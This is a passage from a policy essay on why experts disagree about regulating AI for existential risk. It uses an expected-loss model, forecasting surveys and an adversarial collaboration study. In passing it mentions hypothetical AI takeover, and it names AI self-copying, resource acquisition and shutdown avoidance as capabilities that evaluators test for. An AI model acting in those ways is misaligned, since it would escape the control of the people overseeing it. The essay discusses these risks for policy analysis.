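American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to the economist Charles Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At that value, and on Ng's estimate, the weak law is worth $8.2 million to the whole world, enough to pay ten inspectors $82,000 a year each for a decade. Even a perfect law that removed the entire risk would be worth only $820 million. Extinction is therefore almost irrelevant to policy on this estimate, and a law needs some other justification.

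On Hinton's estimate, the same weak law is worth $82 trillion. That figure uses the American value of a life, which is too high for most of the world, but at a tenth of that value the benefit would still be $8.2 trillion. Someone who accepts Hinton's estimate doesn't need much confidence in regulators to support a law.

If the law makes a catastrophe more likely, r is negative and the result reverses. If r is −1%, the law adds 0.82 expected deaths on Ng's estimate and 8.2 million on Hinton's. The people who most fear a catastrophe should therefore expect the most harm from a bad law.

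Jones applies similar reasoning to public spending. In most of the scenarios in his model, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison is useful but generous to his argument, because officials could count Covid deaths as they occurred. His result also depends on how well safety research works.

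### What the model leaves out

The table leaves out catastrophes short of extinction, which are much more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) on the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among the experts and 70% among the superforecasters. If the event did $100 billion of damage, a law that removed 1% of a 62% chance of it would be worth $620 million. Someone who accepts Ng's figure for extinction could support a law for this reason alone.

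The experts also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median estimate was 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. Even at 1%, the expected death toll is at least 8.2 million.

The model also treats p as known. Suppose a legislator is 99% sure that Ng is right but sees a 1% chance that Hinton is. The legislator's estimate is then about 0.1% per decade, or 8.2 million expected deaths, and the weak law saves 82,000 lives instead of 0.82. Doubt changes the result much less for someone who starts from Hinton's estimate, because even a 50% chance that Ng is right only halves the expected deaths.

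This argument can justify too much, since a 1% chance that some alarming estimate is right would warrant expensive precautions against almost any imaginable disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, models a case in which the risk of extinction grows but stays almost negligible. A government that maximised welfare would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid that risk, particularly if it cared a great deal about the future and AI made the economy grow quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust cost-benefit tests partly for this reason.

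C can include lives as well as money. If a law delayed a medicine that would save 10,000 people a year, 10,000 people would die for each year of delay. That is far more people than the weak law would save on Ng's estimate, but very few compared with the number it would save on Hinton's.

### Forecasts of the technology

The simplest explanation for the dispute is that researchers expect different things from AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tested this in *Why They Disagree*, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many well-known AI researchers. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into present facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. They then used the models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identify the premises behind each conflict.

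Forecasts and beliefs about causes made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements, although they were 39% of the premises. Values made up 11%. LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the risk of catastrophe are at opposite extremes, both treated extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expected personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require extremely complex software to run without a bug for a century or more.

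The study is good evidence about arguments over risk, but arguments over law may involve values more often. When Narayanan and Kapoor say that a state should not restrict people on the basis of contested beliefs, they are making a claim about liberty that no forecast could refute.

Researchers forecast AI's dangers as well as its speed of progress. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted both. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters, who were much less worried about extinction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then. But across the whole tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to their views on existential risk, according to the institute's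 *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress than the experts on at least one question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Expecting rapid progress evidently does not settle whether a person thinks it is dangerous.

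### An attempt to make the two sides agree

In April and May 2023, the same institute tried to find out why thoughtful people disagree so strongly about extinction. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work out together what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024.

The organisers recruited 22 people. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to give estimates above 10%. For eight weeks both groups read background material, debated on a forum and met in video calls, where each person had to summarise the opponent's view. The median sceptic spent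 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes a permanent AI takeover that leaves most people alive and prosperous. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
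|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economic growth exceeds 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
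| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics barely changed their estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4's release. One went from 21% to 18%, mainly because it now seemed fairly likely that the United States and the EU would adopt useful regulation. Estimates like this already account for laws the person expects, so they differ from p in the model, which is the risk without the law. The sceptics may also have expected restraint. They gave a median 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, because of collective decisions, high costs or some other reason, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

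Participants also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that change would come from the concerned side, who would worry less if nobody had found such abilities by 2030. The sceptics would worry more if somebody had, but they thought this very unlikely.

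The groups still disagreed about when AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about what some evidence would mean. Ten participants thought economic growth above 15% would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. Such fast growth might be a sign that AI was dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control it.

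The study is too small to measure opinion, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed. Only two of the sceptics were domain experts, so it is a better test of how superforecasters respond to the case for concern than of how a researcher like LeCun would. It is still evidence against the suggestion in Field's survey that sceptics merely need the safety concepts explained to them, because these sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could summarise the opposing arguments well.

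Their estimates also show how widely the views of people called "sceptics" can differ. A 0.12% chance of everyone dying means about 9.8 million expected deaths, and is roughly 12,000 times Ng's estimate for a century. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Under the model, people with these views could support fairly demanding laws.

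### The standard of proof

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent.

Sceptics often listed the steps that must occur before everyone dies, as Ng did for the Senate, and multiplied their probabilities. Some concerned participants instead listed the things that must go right for people to survive. With five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the sceptics' method gives about a 3% chance of extinction, while the other gives about a 3% chance of survival. Neither method is wrong, but both depend heavily on whether the list is complete and every step is necessary.

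People who want stronger evidence before legislating have a reasonable case, because theoretical arguments about new technology have often failed and a mistaken law can do harm for years. The legal scholar John McGinnis thinks that, for now, governments clearly should not regulate AI to prevent extinction, because this would obstruct progress that brings extraordinary benefits.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes Ng and defends the precautionary principle, which supports acting against a serious danger before it is certain to exist. The paper distinguishes cost-benefit analysis, used to decide whether to act at all, from cost-effectiveness analysis, used to find the cheapest way to reduce a danger. It notes that Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the principle, requires only cost-effectiveness when there is a risk of catastrophe. But this reply will persuade only people who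 already accept that the danger is real enough to reduce, and Ng does not.

One weakness of explaining the split by standards of proof is that people apply them unevenly. Opponents of SB 1047 wanted firm evidence of catastrophic risk but confidently predicted that the bill would ruin start-ups. Supporters wanted developers to give evidence that their models were safe, but had no comparable evidence that written safety protocols prevent disasters. Someone who demanded strong proof of everything would be unsure about r as well as p. A willingness to act on limited evidence also doesn't always lead to support for strict laws. Li's working group advised California to consider dangers nobody had yet observed, but she had opposed SB 1047.

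### What people expect a law to do

Many disputes that seem to be about danger are about r and C, and regulatory capture affects both. Rules with a fixed cost favour established firms. A $500,000 audit is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million and 10% for one that brings in $5 million. Large companies can also shape the rules, because officials depend on their expertise. Ng considers this the main danger of regulating models.

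Companies do influence these laws. Anthropic's requests changed SB 1047, and it later circulated a federal bill of its own. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, though an established firm that wanted protection from competitors should have welcomed it. Safety advocates also complained that Anthropic had made the rules too weak. Weakening the rules is a different kind of capture, which moves r towards zero and may not keep competitors out. Someone who fears both capture and catastrophe should therefore want a more independent regulator, roughly as Karpf did when he objected to companies choosing their own inspectors. So the risk of capture is a better argument against a particular law than against all such laws.

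Concentration of power raises a similar problem, because an official who can stop a dangerous model can also stop one for political reasons or to favour one country. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Such an order might reassure someone who wants governments to be able to act quickly, but alarm a researcher abroad whose work depends on the models.

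Leaving AI unregulated could also concentrate power. If AI progresses rapidly, the institute's median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Some forecasters pointed to AI's usefulness for surveillance and censorship. The institute did not ask them to compare a world with strict AI laws to one without them, so the forecast does not show which is safer. Bengio, Narayanan and Kapoor all worry about concentrated power, but only Bengio wants licences for powerful models.

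Rivalry with China can make a safety law increase the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an American developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a law would halve it. A less careful Chinese developer would have a 20% chance if it took the lead. If there is a 10% chance that the law causes the American developer to lose the lead, the total risk falls to 6.5%. If there is a 50% chance, the total risk rises to 12.5%. The law reduces the risk only if the chance of losing the lead is below one in three. Two people who agree on how dangerous each developer is can therefore still disagree about the law, if they disagree about how likely it is to put China ahead.

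Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much also depends on safety research. In his model, a regulator wants to limit the monthly risk of losing control of AI and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot catch up. In his main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so with the 12-month delay it can last 30.

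That leaves time to spare. But if safety research were half as productive, the work would take about 34 months, and no policy could satisfy both limits. Gan proposes that a developer work only on safety at first and then resume development, using its growing supply of computing power to keep up its former pace. If research is just productive enough for this to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. In the notation of the expected-loss model, r is about 89%.

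Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Amodei thinks current models have made such research much more productive, which is one reason he now favours slowing down. Someone who accepted the 75% figure but thought safety research was making no progress could reasonably expect the same delay to achieve very little. This disagreement is about r alone, so evidence about p would not resolve it.

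### Employers and financial interests

Financial interests explain companies' behaviour fairly well. Most large developers opposed SB 1047, which would have cost them money and exposed them to lawsuits.

Such interests explain less about what individual researchers believe. Of the employees who publicly supported SB 1047, 37 contradicted their own employers. LeCun kept his opinion after leaving Meta, and Coxon gave up shares when he resigned from Anthropic. An interest can still influence people without making them dishonest, for instance by affecting which arguments they hear at work. Recruitment can have a similar effect, because someone who thinks a laboratory is reckless is less likely to apply for a job there.

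Even a completely selfish person needs to estimate the danger before deciding whether to support a law. Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares and expects a law to reduce their value by 10%, a loss of $200,000. If the law would cut the employee's own risk of death from 10% to 5%, that reduction is worth $500,000 to them at the value of life used above, so they should support the law. If it would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, the reduction is worth only $50,000, so they should oppose it. We therefore can't predict someone's position from their finances without also knowing what they expect from AI.

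### Communities and funding

Critics often attribute fear of catastrophe to the effective altruism movement and its money. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to the movement, paid for the adversarial collaboration, for example, and its staff recommended concerned participants and some of the reading given to the sceptics. People who share funders, friends and reading lists may come to agree for reasons other than evidence.

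Some of the results fit this explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how participants would respond if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. The concerned group would have become much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their estimates. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more concerned. Each group trusted its own experts, so the sceptics also relied on a community.

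Rosenberg and colleagues think this probably reflects a belief that trusted people change their minds for good reasons, not a wish to conform. If so, the behaviour is sensible, since nobody can check every argument alone. But it also lets errors spread through a community and leads its members to discount corrections from outside.

Funding is a weaker explanation than trust. Donors tend to support people who already share their concerns, so a link between grants and opinions doesn't show that the grants changed anyone's mind. Hinton and Bengio were well known in machine learning long before they warned about extinction, and when Bengio gave his warning, he distanced himself from longtermism, an idea influential among effective altruists. Old professional ties don't guarantee agreement either. Constantin notes that Ng worked with both Amodei and Altman earlier in their careers, and all three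 now disagree with one another about how dangerous AI is or what to do about it.

### The exceptions and what they rule out

Some people who doubt that AI will cause extinction still want to regulate it, so fear of extinction can't be the only reason for regulation. They include Gebru and her colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Ng, although they want different rules. Their reasons concern other losses, which the model can include as further terms. The EU's AI Act already combines both kinds of concern. Constantin reports that it lists cyberattacks, disinformation and loss of control in the same paragraph on systemic risks.

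Other people fear a catastrophe but object to a particular measure. Hinton rejected the 2023 pause as unrealistic, and in June 2024 Amodei thought the regulation in SB 1047 was premature. Toner thinks AI could help terrorists but opposes strict nonproliferation. They have a high or moderate p but doubt that the measure has a large enough r. If fear of AI alone determined people's positions, they would support these measures.

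Finally, people with the same employer take opposite sides. In 2024 LeCun, at Meta, attacked SB 1047 while three other Meta employees asked Newsom to sign it. At Berkeley, Russell supported the bill and Stoica opposed it. At Anthropic two years later, Coxon resigned because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives, while Amodei argued that it could do more good by staying at the frontier.

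The table compares the proposed explanations against these cases.

| Driver | What it affects | Evidence for it | Cases it explains badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the technology | p | Hinton and Bengio became alarmed when their forecasts changed | Gebru and colleagues, who want regulation without fearing extinction |
| Standard of proof | How people act when p is uncertain | Sceptics in the collaboration gave little weight to theoretical arguments | Li, who accepted early action but opposed SB 1047 |
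| Expected effects of law | r and C | Li and Bengio split over SB 1047, then backed similar disclosure laws | LeCun and Ng, who also reject the danger itself |
| Employer and finances | Who pays C | Large developers opposed SB 1047 | LeCun after Meta; employees who contradicted their companies |
| Communities and funding | Whose evidence people trust | Each side would follow its own experts | Hinton and Bengio, who changed their minds late in established careers |

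Researchers' forecasts of the danger and the effects they expect from legal limits together explain the most cases. Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether there is a serious danger to prevent because their forecasts differ. Researchers who see the same danger can still disagree about how to prevent it because they expect different effects from legal limits. The standard of proof matters most for those who are unsure about both the danger and the effects. Employers and communities probably influence all of these judgements, but an outsider can rarely use them to predict which side a particular researcher will take.

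Amodei's change of position is harder to attribute to any one of these. Between 2024 and 2026 he came to expect faster progress, saw agents attack real systems, and decided that safety research had become more productive. Meanwhile his company, Anthropic, grew large enough to prepare a public share sale and to comply easily with rules that might burden a smaller competitor. He supports a waiting period that would mostly restrict the leading developer. This is some evidence of sincerity while Anthropic is near the front, but it would be weaker if the company fell behind.
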